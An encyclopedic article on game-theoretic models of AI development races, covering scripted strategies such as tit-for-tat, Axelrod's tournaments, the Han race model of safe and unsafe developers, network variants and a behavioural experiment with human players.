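# Scripted adversary strategies in wargames and simulations of AI arms races

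## What a scripted adversary is and why AI races are modelled as repeated games

A scripted adversary is a simulated rival that follows a rule the designer fixed before play began. The rival may respond to events, for example by answering a hostile move with one of its own, but it does not learn and has no goals of its own. Scripted adversaries appear in wargames, laboratory experiments and mathematical models of arms races. Researchers also use them to study competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI), where the fear is that companies or states will skimp on safety because each expects the other to get ahead.

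The simplest model of an AI race has two developers and a series of rounds. In each round a developer works either carefully, taking precautions that cost time, or fast, leaving them out. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. A single round of this kind resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented around 1950 and that has two moves, "cooperate" (here, careful) and "defect" (here, fast). The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gave the outcomes these values:

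| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 points each | 0 for the developer, 5 for the rival |
| Developer is fast | 5 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 1 point each |

If the rival is careful, a developer earns 5 points by going fast and 3 by taking care. If the rival goes fast, the developer earns 1 point by going fast and none by taking care. Going fast scores higher either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3 each by taking care. Any payoffs in this order make a prisoner's dilemma, provided that steady cooperation also beats taking turns exploiting each other (here, 3 points a round against an average of 2.5).

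We don't know whether a real AI race has payoffs in this order. Suppose racing carries an expected loss, for example from accidents, that falls only on the developer that races. If the loss is less than 1 point, the dilemma remains. If it is between 1 and 2 points, a developer does best to race when its rival holds back and to hold back when its rival races, as in the game of chicken. If it is more than 2 points, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so there is no dilemma. The model also leaves out enforceable promises and doesn't let either player quit or eliminate the other, although a real developer with a large enough lead might eliminate its competitor.

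### Why the rounds repeat

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. Repeating the game can give them one, because a fast move today may provoke a fast move from the rival tomorrow. Axelrod describes Lewis Richardson's classic model of arms races as essentially a prisoner's dilemma that nations play once a year with their budgets. AI races can be modelled the same way, because developers release one system after another while watching their competitors.

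If players knew which round was last, both would defect in it, because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Foreseeing this, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Models therefore usually assume a fixed chance, *w*, that another round will follow. (*w* can also account for the fact that players may value later gains less.) A payoff of 1 point in every round is then worth 1 + *w* + *w*² + ..., or 1/(1 − *w*). With *w* at 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and 3 points a round is worth 30.

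### Strategies, scripts and other kinds of rival

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for every possible history of play. Four strategies recur in the study of races. An always-racing player defects in every round, and an always-cautious player cooperates in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. Models of AI races use the first three under the names Always Unsafe, Always Safe and Conditionally Safe.

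Rivals differ in how much of their behaviour the designer fixes in advance. An unconditional script, such as always racing, does not depend on the other player's moves. A reactive script bases the next move on what has happened so far. An optimising player instead has a goal, usually the highest score, and looks for the best response, which is the strategy that scores highest given what the other player does. Free players are people or language models (AI systems that produce text and can be asked for a move). They may adopt any rule, drop it halfway or follow none.

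Tit-for-tat is a scripted adversary. It responds to every move, but its rule stays the same throughout the game, and anyone who knows that rule can predict each reply. DOWNING, a program from a tournament that Axelrod ran, is an optimising player. It estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then chose whatever it expected to give the best long-run score. Its code never changed, but its behaviour towards a particular rival shifted with these estimates.

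The other player's best plan depends on the script. The following table shows the total a developer can expect from each of three simple plans against each of the four scripts, with *w* at 0.9.

| Rival's script | Always careful | Always fast | Alternating, fast first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 30 | 50 | 40.5 |
| Always racing | 0 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 9.3 |

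Racing is a self-interested developer's best reply both to a rival that always races and to one that is always cautious. Both scripts are unconditional, so the developer gains nothing by being cautious, whereas reactive scripts can reward caution. Axelrod states the general result as a proposition that, when the future matters enough, no single strategy is best against every strategy the other player might use.

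### How likely the next round must be

A developer facing grim trigger does at least as well by staying cautious as by going fast if *w* is at least 1/2. Permanent caution earns 3/(1 − *w*) points in total. Going fast earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) gives 3 for caution and 5 − 4*w* for going fast, which are equal when *w* is 1/2. No punishment in this game is harsher than grim trigger, so when *w* is below 1/2, no threat of retaliation can make permanent caution the better plan.

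Tit-for-tat requires a higher *w* than grim trigger to keep a developer cautious. A developer who always races earns the same against either strategy, so if that were the only alternative to caution, the threshold would again be 1/2. But tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, so the developer can also defect, cooperate during one round of punishment, then defect again. This alternation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − *w*²) in total. Steady caution earns at least as much only if 3(1 + *w*) is at least 5, that is, if *w* is at least 2/3. When *w* is 0.6, for instance, caution earns 7.5, permanent racing 6.5 and alternation 7.8, so the developer would do best to stay cautious against grim trigger but to alternate against tit-for-tat.

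The thresholds correspond to games that last two and three rounds on average. An ordinary commercial rivalry can easily last that long, but developers who believe that the next system may settle the contest have less reason to expect that many rounds.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows which script it faces. Grim trigger looks stronger because it threatens a larger punishment, but the threat can deter only a player who knows about it. A player who learns of it by defecting has already triggered the punishment.

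### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod wanted to learn which strategy does well when players don't know their opponent's rule. For the tournament described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), he recruited mainly experts in game theory, who each submitted a computer program. The fourteen entries played games of 200 moves against one another, against copies of themselves and against a program that moved at random. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 points a game. The winner was tit-for-tat, the shortest program, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It averaged 504 points a game.

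Tit-for-tat won because it drew long runs of cooperation out of many different programs, while the programs that tried to exploit others lowered their own scores. It could not outscore its opponent in any single game, because it defects only in response to a defection and so never defects more often than its opponent. Axelrod called a rule "nice" if it was never the first to defect. The eight highest-scoring rules were all nice, with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the other rules averaged 401. The lowest-scoring nice rule was grim trigger, entered under the name FRIEDMAN. It never cooperated again after a single defection by its opponent, and single defections were common in this tournament.

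The ranking among the nice rules, however, depended a good deal on two weak programs, especially DOWNING. DOWNING initially assumed that its opponents were unresponsive, so it defected on its first two moves. Tit-for-tat and the runner-up happened to reply in a way that led it to revise this assumption and cooperate, but its games with the other nice rules deteriorated. A small change to DOWNING would have changed the order. If it had initially assumed that its opponents were responsive, it would have won the tournament with 542 points.

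Axelrod then circulated the results and ran a larger contest, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). All 62 entrants could study the earlier results. The length of the games was now uncertain, with each move having a 0.00346 chance of being the last. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

How much of this was the rule and how much the company it kept? Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code to run on modern computers and replayed the contest 25,000 times with different random draws. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. A more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31%. Adding between one and four newcomers to the field did little harm to tit-for-tat, which still won between 61% and 85% of the time. But when the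 researchers put all 209 additional strategies from a modern library into the field at once, making 272, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Most of the places above it went to rules that machine-learning methods had tuned. (The tuning took place before the tournament, so these rules count as scripts too, though no person wrote out their replies.)

Knight and colleagues' explanation is that the original field was unusually friendly. Its programs cooperated on 75% of moves, and many of the people who wrote them had tit-for-tat in mind. The result is robust for fields like that one, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting tit-for-tat to do well against other kinds of rivals. This matters for models of AI races because the modeller has to choose the rivals.

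### One misread move

So far every player has seen every move correctly. Game theorists call it noise when players carry out or observe a move wrongly, and tit-for-tat copes badly with it. Suppose developers A and B both play tit-for-tat and have been careful for four rounds. In round 5, B mistakes A's careful move for a fast one.

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | careful (B sees "fast") | careful |
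| 6 | careful | fast |
| 7 | fast | careful |
| 8 | careful | fast |

B retaliates in round 6 for a defection that never happened. A sees B's move as unprovoked and retaliates in round 7, and from then on the two take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and neither rule ends the sequence. A further error may restore cooperation or leave both defecting in every round.

One of Axelrod's games shows how far this can go, although the cause there was deliberate defection rather than error. JOSS was a version of tit-for-tat that defected one time in ten after its opponent had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, it defected on move 6, which set off alternating defections, and again on move 25, after which both programs defected until the end. They finished with 241 and 236 points, when each could have earned 600 through cooperation. Two grim-trigger players would do even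 worse, since one misread move ends their cooperation permanently.

A more forgiving strategy prevents or shortens this retaliation. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so B would have ignored the apparent defection in round 5 and both sides would have kept cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat usually retaliates but sometimes cooperates anyway. If it forgives one defection in three, a misread move leads to an average of two retaliatory moves before cooperation resumes.

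The evidence on how much noise matters is mixed. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive the other's last move, and tit-for-tat still won. Knight and colleagues reran the entries from the second tournament with a 1% chance that an intended move would flip. Overall cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped from first place to behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth and had a built-in way out of alternating defections. The two tests used different sets of entries and different types of error, so their results need not conflict. The later test is also not quite fair to the original entrants, many of whom would have allowed for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

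### Why script a rival at all

The main reason to use a scripted adversary is experimental control. If two people play each other and cooperation collapses, it is hard to say which of them was responsible, because each was reacting to the other. If every participant plays against the same script, any difference between them comes from the participants or from chance. Psychologists had played tit-for-tat against human subjects in this way before the tournaments, and found that it drew a good degree of cooperation. A script also lets the analyst calculate the best response exactly, as in the thresholds above, and then measure how far people fall short of it.

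The other reason to use a script is that it needs no recruiting, payment or rest. Knight and colleagues could work out the winner of almost 79 million hypothetical tournaments, a number that no study with human players could approach. Designers of military wargames use scripts for similar reasons, since they must otherwise staff a red team to play the adversary.

A script is also a plausible model of an organisation. Axelrod points out that strategies in his framework need not come from calculation and may reflect standard operating procedures, habits or rules of thumb, which are common in large companies and governments.

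The worry is that a real rival would change its procedures once it saw how others were behaving, as contestants did between Axelrod's tournaments. After the first one, Axelrod reported that tit-for-two-tats would have won with 532 points if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. Other contestants had read the same report and concluded that forgiving opponents could be exploited. One of them wrote TESTER, which defects on its first move to test the opponent's response. If the opponent retaliates, TESTER offers cooperation and plays tit-for-tat from then on; otherwise it soon settles into defecting on every other move. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never responds to this pattern. In that phase TESTER averages 4 points a move and tit-for-two-tats 1.5. TESTER did badly against programs that were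 quicker to retaliate and finished only 46th, but tit-for-two-tats was no longer facing the field it would have beaten in the first tournament.

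## Always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe developers: the Han race model

In evolutionary models, players can change strategy between contests, as Axelrod's contestants did between tournaments. Each player follows a fixed script within a contest and afterwards tends to copy scripts that have earned more, so the mix of scripts in the population changes. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a race between AI developers to learn when competition would produce careful development by itself and when regulation would be needed. Several later papers start from their model.

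### The rules of the race

Two developers race to complete *W* development steps, and the first to finish gains dominance of some field of AI. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs *c* and completes one step. Unsafe work avoids this cost and completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. A developer who always works safely therefore needs *W* rounds to finish, while one who always works unsafely needs only *W*/*s*.

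In every round, the two developers split a fixed market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first also wins a much larger prize *B*, which the developers share if they tie.

Unsafe work carries two risks. In each unsafe round, others find out with probability *p_fo*, and the developer then earns nothing from the market in that round. A developer who works unsafely throughout the race also has a probability *p_r* of suffering a setback and losing all its winnings. The setback risk is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, so a developer who works unsafely in half the rounds runs half the risk.

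The payoffs for a single round are as follows. The last column uses the values used in many of the paper's examples (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5) and assumes that nobody detects unsafe work.

| Developer / rival | Label | Developer's payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe | SS | *b*/2 − *c* | 1 |
| Safe / unsafe | SU | (1 − *p_fo*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *p_fo* *b* − *c* | 0.6 |
| Unsafe / safe | US | (1 − *p_fo*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | 2.4 |
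| Unsafe / unsafe | UU | (1 − *p_fo*²)*b*/2 | 2 |

Two unsafe developers earn 2 points each and two safe ones earn 1 each, because the market pays the same total either way and only the safe developers bear the cost of precautions. If setbacks never happened and nobody detected unsafe work, the developers would have no reason to be careful, individually or as a pair, so these payoffs alone do not create a prisoner's dilemma. Any conflict between private and shared interest has to come from the risk of setbacks.

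### Three scripts

Each developer follows one of three scripts: Always Safe (AS), Always Unsafe (AU) or Conditionally Safe (CS), the race version of tit-for-tat. Han and colleagues included CS because a company or country that sees a competitor cutting corners may do the same to avoid falling behind.

The next table gives the average payoff per round for the script on the left against the script at the top.

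| | AS | AU | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | *B*/2*W* + SS | SU | *B*/2*W* + SS |
| AU | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/*W* + US) | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/2*W* + UU) | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/*W* + (*s*/*W*)[US + (*W*/*s* − 1)UU]) |
| CS | *B*/2*W* + SS | (*s*/*W*)[SU + (*W*/*s* − 1)UU] | *B*/2*W* + SS |

Two developers who both play safe tie and share the prize, so each gets *B*/2 spread over *W* rounds. AU finishes before AS and takes the whole prize in *W*/*s* rounds, or *sB*/*W* per round. Against AU, CS plays safe in the first round and unsafe in the rest.

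With a race of 100 steps, a prize of 10,000 and a setback risk of 0.6, the payoffs are:

| | AS | AU | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| AU | 61.0 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| CS | 51 | 2.0 | 51 |

Each developer earns 51 points a round if everyone is careful and 30.8 if everyone races, but a single racer among careful developers earns about 61.

### How a script spreads

The population usually has 100 developers. From time to time one of them compares its average payoff, *f*, with another's, *g*, and copies the other's script with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*g* − *f*))), where β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. At β = 0, the probability is 50% whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73% chance of copying one whose payoff is 10 points higher.

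Occasionally a developer tries a script at random. Han and colleagues assume that this happens so rarely that each new script has either taken over the population or died out before the next one appears. Almost all the time, then, every developer follows the same script, and a script's "frequency" in their results is the share of time that the whole population follows it. A frequency of 90% for AU means that all developers follow AU 90% of the time, not that 90 out of 100 developers follow it at once.

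AU prevails over AS if a lone AU developer is more likely to convert a population of AS developers than a lone AS developer is to convert a population of AU developers. In a large population, this can be tested by adding each script's payoff against itself to its payoff against the other script. The script with the larger total prevails, a condition known as risk dominance. In the example, AS totals 51 + 0.6 = 51.6 and AU totals 30.8 + 61.0 = 91.8, so the population spends most of its time racing.

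### When the prize is near

The prize counts as near when *B*/*W*, the prize spread over the whole race, is much larger than *b*, the income from the market. In the example, *B*/*W* is 100 and *b* is 4. When the prize is near, market income hardly affects the result, and two thresholds remain.

Developers as a group earn more from caution if the setback risk *p_r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, since *B*/2*W* is then greater than (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/2*W*. Imitation favours caution only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), since *B*/2*W* must be greater than (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*). With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

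| Setback risk | Pays developers more as a group | Spreads by imitation | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe work | Unsafe work | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | Safe work | Safe work | Compliance |

Han and colleagues conclude that when the prize is near, regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone. In the upper part of that zone, where the risk is above about 0.67, a lone racer among AS developers earns less than they do, so a careful population would tend to stay careful. But a lone careful developer among racers does far worse, and random changes of script lead from caution to racing more often than from racing to caution.

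The problem is worse with five developers than with two: the lower threshold stays at 0.33, but the upper one rises to 0.94. This is because a larger group is more likely to include a racer, and a single racer is enough to take the prize from everyone else.

The group in these comparisons includes only the developers. The paper also considers setbacks that cost a careful rival some or all of its payoff. These don't change the thresholds for a near prize, because a careful developer who has lost the race has little payoff left to lose. Neither version counts harm to the public. Counting it would lower the level of risk at which caution becomes the better outcome, so part of the model's innovation zone would fall in the dilemma zone.

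### Why copying the rival does not help in a short race

Han and colleagues also ran the near-prize race with only AS and AU, to isolate the effect of the reactive script. The results were similar, with the same thresholds. This is surprising given how well tit-for-tat did in Axelrod's tournaments.

An always unsafe developer (AU) earns 61.0 points a round against an always safe one and 60.8 against a conditionally safe one (CS), so CS's retaliation barely lowers AU's payoff. AU gains a half-step lead in the first round, while CS is still acting safely. CS then works as fast as AU but never closes the gap, so AU takes the whole prize and loses only a little market income.

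Retaliation is ineffective in this race because nearly all the payoff comes at the finish, not because of the number of rounds as such. The race lasts about 67 rounds, whereas an expected three rounds were enough for tit-for-tat to make steady cooperation worthwhile in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, where every round counted equally. With a prize of 10,000 and a market worth 4 points a round, the market would take 2,500 rounds to yield as much as the prize, and retaliation has no time to work in a race much shorter than that.

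For the same reason, detection has little effect on a race when the prize is near. A developer caught working unsafely loses that round's market income but keeps its place in the race. Detection still has little effect even if the developer also loses market income for many later rounds.

### When the prize is distant

If *W* is a million, the prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 points a round, so which script does better depends on market income. With a setback risk of 0.6, AU dominates when the prize is near, and AS and CS dominate when it is distant.

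AS and CS have different thresholds in this setting. The following table shows how high the setback risk must be for each condition to hold, using the paper's formulas and the same example values.

| Chance of detection per round | Caution pays the group more | AS prevails over AU | CS prevails over AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

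Without detection, at setback risks between 0.50 and 0.64, CS can sustain careful development but AS alone cannot, even though every developer would earn more if all were careful. Before allowing for setbacks, a racer earns 2.4 points a round against a rival who stays careful but only 2 against one who retaliates, and retaliating raises the rival's own income from 0.6 to 2. Over a million rounds, CS loses practically nothing by being careful in the first.

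Once the chance of detection approaches 0.4, AS becomes the stronger of the two strategies, because a developer that retaliates by cutting corners can itself be caught. An AS developer avoids that risk and takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught.

CS can also keep developers too cautious, at least by the model's measure of welfare. Without detection, it keeps the population careful at setback risks between 0.25 and 0.50, where developers would get higher payoffs if they all raced. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in a long race, for example by weakening monitoring.

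That advice depends heavily on who bears the setback risk. In the payoff table, *p_r* reduces AU's earnings but not CS's, even though CS works unsafely in every round but the first against AU. This makes little difference when the prize is near, because CS has lost it anyway, but it gives CS a considerable advantage when the prize is distant. The paper also analyses a case in which a setback wipes out both developers' earnings. The threshold for CS without detection then rises from 0.25 to 0.50, exactly the point at which caution becomes better for the group, so there is no longer a case for encouraging risk-taking.

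### Developers on a network

In the models described so far, any developer is equally likely to meet any other. In reality, some companies compete in many markets and others in only one or two. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks, where each one races against its neighbours, adds up the payoffs and imitates only those neighbours. The model includes AS and AU but not CS.

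On a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly changed. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe work became much less common in the dilemma zone of the near-prize race. The reduction was largest on networks where a developer's neighbours also tended to be neighbours of one another. When the prize was distant, however, unsafe work sometimes increased on these networks, even where caution would have benefited the group more.

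Most of the improvement depends on hubs earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, as if every connection had a cost, the results were again close to those on the grid. A company that competes in ten markets has to pay for work in all ten, so it isn't obvious which version is more realistic.

The same study tested what it calls safety zealots, developers who work safely in every race and never copy anyone. They are more strictly scripted than the other AS developers, who may switch scripts between races. With a near prize and a setback risk of 0.5, turning the hubs into zealots sharply reduced unsafe work among the other developers. With a distant prize, a single zealot at the largest hub of a 1,000-developer network made the whole population work safely in most runs, even where unsafe work would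 have had a higher payoff. In a population without a network, turning 10% of developers into zealots had very little effect.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other models in which a small share of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation, although this depends on how strongly players imitate success. The zealot result is suggestive at best for AI policy. It assumes that other developers copy the hub's safety practices because the hub is profitable, but they might copy something else about it.

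### Retaliation that slows the rival down

The conditionally safe script (CS) fails in a short race because it only matches its rival's speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a script that works safely but slows down a rival that has just worked unsafely, which also slows the punisher. A developer might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. Such punishment threatens the rival's chance of winning the prize, and it generally reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone. If the punishment is strong enough to bring both developers to a standstill, the punishing script prevails over the always unsafe script (AU) throughout that zone.

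However, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little also spreads in the innovation zone, where unsafe work gives developers higher payoffs. Rewards, in which a careful developer speeds up another careful one, avoid this problem but are usually weaker. They help against AU only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. The rewarding script stays rare because AS developers accept the help without returning it.

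In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let developers decide before the race whether to pledge to work safely. The pledge holds only if both sides make it, and only those who break it are punished. This reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone without suppressing it where the risk was low, since developers who wanted to take risks could openly decline to pledge. But if punishing others slowed the punisher too much, some developers pledged and cheated.

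### What the scripts leave out

All developers in these models judge success by the same payoff. None comes to value safety for its own sake, or cares more about stopping a particular rival than about winning. Developers can switch scripts between races by imitating others, but they can't switch during a race in response to an accident, a new law or a change of leadership. A real race for dominance might happen only once, leaving no earlier results to imitate.

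Developers also have equal resources, since each faces the same safety cost, gains the same speed from cutting corners and competes for the same prize. The network version varies the number of rivals but not budgets, talent or computing power. A developer with a large enough advantage could take every precaution and still finish first, but this cannot happen in the model because safe work always advances one step a round.

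CS responds to the rival's last move without regard to who is ahead, which is probably the most serious omission. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that human players' choices were associated with both the rival's last move and the state of the race.

Position matters under the model's rules. The setback risk is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, so a developer facing AS doesn't need to work unsafely in every round. In a race of 100 steps, it could work unsafely in two rounds and safely in the rest, and still finish a round ahead. If constant racing carried a setback risk of 0.6, this developer's risk would be about 1.2%, and it would earn about 101 points a round, compared with 61 for AU. Even if the risk for constant racing were 0.9, well inside the compliance zone, it would earn about 100, nearly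 twice what AS developers earn against each other.

CS would cope better with such a sprint early in the race, because it would copy both unsafe moves and draw level one round after the sprint ended. But a developer who knew the length of the race could save the sprint for the end. After 97 safe rounds, two unsafe rounds would take that developer to step 100, while CS, having copied only the first unsafe move, would be half a step short.

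## People racing in pairs: the 2026 behavioural experiment

Developers in the Han model follow their scripts exactly. Fernández Domingos and Han tested what people would do in such a race by pairing volunteers online and asking each to run a company that competed with the other's. Both players could change course at any point, so they were adaptive opponents rather than scripted adversaries. The two researchers then built an evolutionary model of the same race, using scripted players, to help explain what participants had done. The model includes one script that earlier models lacked, and adding it changes which behaviour the model favours.

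### The rules of the game

The rounds work as in the Han model's example without detection. A safe move advances the player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. If both players choose safe, each earns 1 point; if both choose unsafe, each earns 2. If their choices differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average race lasts nine rounds. Players therefore can't save an unsafe move for a round they know to be the last.

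*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later study in which language models played the same game, describes how it ends. The player with more progress when the race stops wins a prize of 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, then face the risk of a setback. As before, the risk is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, and a setback wipes out all the player's earnings. The maximum risk, for a player who is always unsafe, is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who finishes behind keeps their round earnings, no matter how often they were unsafe.

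The risk of a setback is again the only reason to play safe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two players who always play safe earn more in total than two who always play unsafe when the maximum risk is above about 13%. The versions with maximum risks of 60% and 90% are therefore social dilemmas, while the 10% version is just below the threshold.

### Four scripts over nine rounds

The evolutionary model contains the strategies Always Safe (AS), Always Unsafe (AU), Conditionally Safe (CS) and a new one, Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS). A CAS developer starts with an unsafe move, then copies the rival's last move in every later round. Pham and colleagues call this strategy Conditional Unsafe, and it is known as suspicious tit-for-tat in the older literature on the prisoner's dilemma.

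The following table gives a developer's expected total in a race of exactly nine rounds. These figures were calculated for this table from the rules and are not results of the experiment. For example, AU against AS earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 points from the rounds and 100 from the prize, and keeps this 121.6 with a probability of 0.9, 0.4 or 0.1.

| Rival's script | Developer's script | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
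|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | AS or CS | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| AS | AU | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| AS | CAS | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| CS | AS or CS | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| CS | AU | 106.6 | 47.4 | 11.8 |
| CS | CAS | 108.0 | 76.3 | 57.2 |
| AU | AS | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| AU | CS | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| AU | AU or CAS | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| CAS | AS | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| CAS | CS | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| CAS | AU or CAS | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

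A rival scripted to stay safe loses to a single unsafe move. Against AS, a CAS developer gains half a step in the first round, copies its rival's safe moves for the other eight and wins by that half step. Because it is unsafe in only one of nine rounds, it runs a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10% even in the most dangerous version, where the maximum is 90%. Its expected score in that version is 99.4 points, compared with 59 for playing safe in every round. AU wins the same prize but runs nine times the risk. The difference hardly matters when the maximum risk is 10%, but when it is 90%, AU's expected score falls to 12.2 points.

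CAS opens with an unsafe move and CS responds with one in round 2, after which they alternate, with CAS unsafe in odd rounds and CS in even rounds. After nine rounds, CAS has made five unsafe moves and CS four, so CAS is half a step ahead and wins the prize. After ten rounds, each has made five and they tie. Each then expects 61.8, 45.5 or 35.8 points at the three risk levels. The extra round therefore reduces CAS's expected total by between a third and nearly half, and gives CS a share of the prize. The stopping rule produces an odd number of rounds five times out of nine. Averaged over all possible lengths, CAS expects 86.8, 61.6 or 46.6 points against CS.

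*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a single act of forgiveness would end such an exchange in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Forgiveness is much less attractive in the race. If CS overlooked the opening move, both players would be careful from then on, but CS would stay half a step behind and finish with 8.6 points. If it retaliates, it draws level after every even round. Alternation is also less of a punishment in this game, because it gives each player an average of 1.5 points a round, compared with 1 point for mutual caution.

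The best script against AU depends on the maximum risk. CS is careful in the first round and unsafe afterwards, so it stays half a step behind AU. It never wins, but losers escape setbacks, so it keeps 16.6 points. A developer playing AU instead would tie and expect 27.2 points at a maximum risk of 60%, but only 6.8 at 90%. In the 90% version, the most dangerous one, CS therefore does better than AU. This result depends on the rule that losers escape setbacks, which is hard to defend as a description of real AI development because a company that released an unsafe system slightly later than its competitor could still suffer an accident.

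### Which script spreads

Fernández Domingos and Han let the four scripts compete by imitation, as in the Han model. In their reference setting, developers respond strongly to differences in payoff and occasionally try a script at random. Under these conditions, AU prevails when the maximum risk is below about 20%, CAS between about 20% and 60%, and CS above that.

AU and CAS behave identically against each other and against their own kind, because both answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves. They differ only when they meet the occasional AS or CS developer. At low risk, AU does better against CS because it always wins, while CAS often only ties. As the risk grows, AU loses more from its unsafe moves against careful rivals, and CAS avoids most of those moves. CS replaces CAS once CAS no longer gains by exploiting it. At a maximum risk of 60%, CAS still averages 61.6 points against CS, slightly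 more than the 59 that CS earns against its own kind. By the same calculation, this advantage disappears at about 65%.

The change from AU to CAS barely affects behaviour. In a population made up entirely of CAS developers, every race starts with two unsafe moves and each player copies the other, so nobody ever plays safe, even though the strategy allows it. Unsafe play in the model is therefore almost universal at both 10% and 60%, and almost absent at 90%.

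### Results depend on the menu of scripts

Fernández Domingos and Han assess how much difference the fourth script makes partly by looking for Nash equilibria, situations in which no single developer could earn more by switching to another available script. If only AS and AU are available, universal AS is an equilibrium whenever the maximum risk is above about 52%, because a lone AU developer loses too much to setbacks. Once the conditional scripts are available, universal AS is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a lone CAS developer can take the prize with one unsafe move.

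Something similar happens to CS at a maximum risk of 60%. A lone AU developer in a CS population expects 47.4 points, while the others earn 59, so a model with only AS, AU and CS would contain a stable careful population. Adding CAS removes that stability even though the payoffs are unchanged, because a lone CAS developer averages 61.6 points. An analyst who left out CAS could conclude that the main task is to get developers to be careful at the same time, but they would not stay careful if CAS were available.

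Earlier models often left out CAS. Han and colleagues used only three scripts for simplicity, and Cimpeanu and colleagues used only AS and AU to isolate the effect of networks. Adding CAS would not necessarily overturn their results. Their races end when someone completes a set number of steps, and an extra script can make little difference, as CS did when the prize was near. But neither study tests a careful population against a developer that cuts corners once and then behaves. This matters for the safety zealots in the network model, who never retaliate, so CAS would easily exploit them under the new game's rules.

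The four scripts leave out strategies that use the round number, although participants knew that the race could not end before round five. A developer could play safe for four rounds and unsafe in every round from the fifth. CS copies each unsafe move one round late, so this developer would be half a step ahead whenever the race stopped. Over all possible race lengths, its expected score against CS is about 64.5 points at a maximum risk of 90%, compared with the 59 that CS earns against itself. The careful equilibrium that holds against CAS in the most dangerous version would therefore not hold against this fifth script. Imitation would not necessarily favour racing, though, because the new script would also have to score well against itself.

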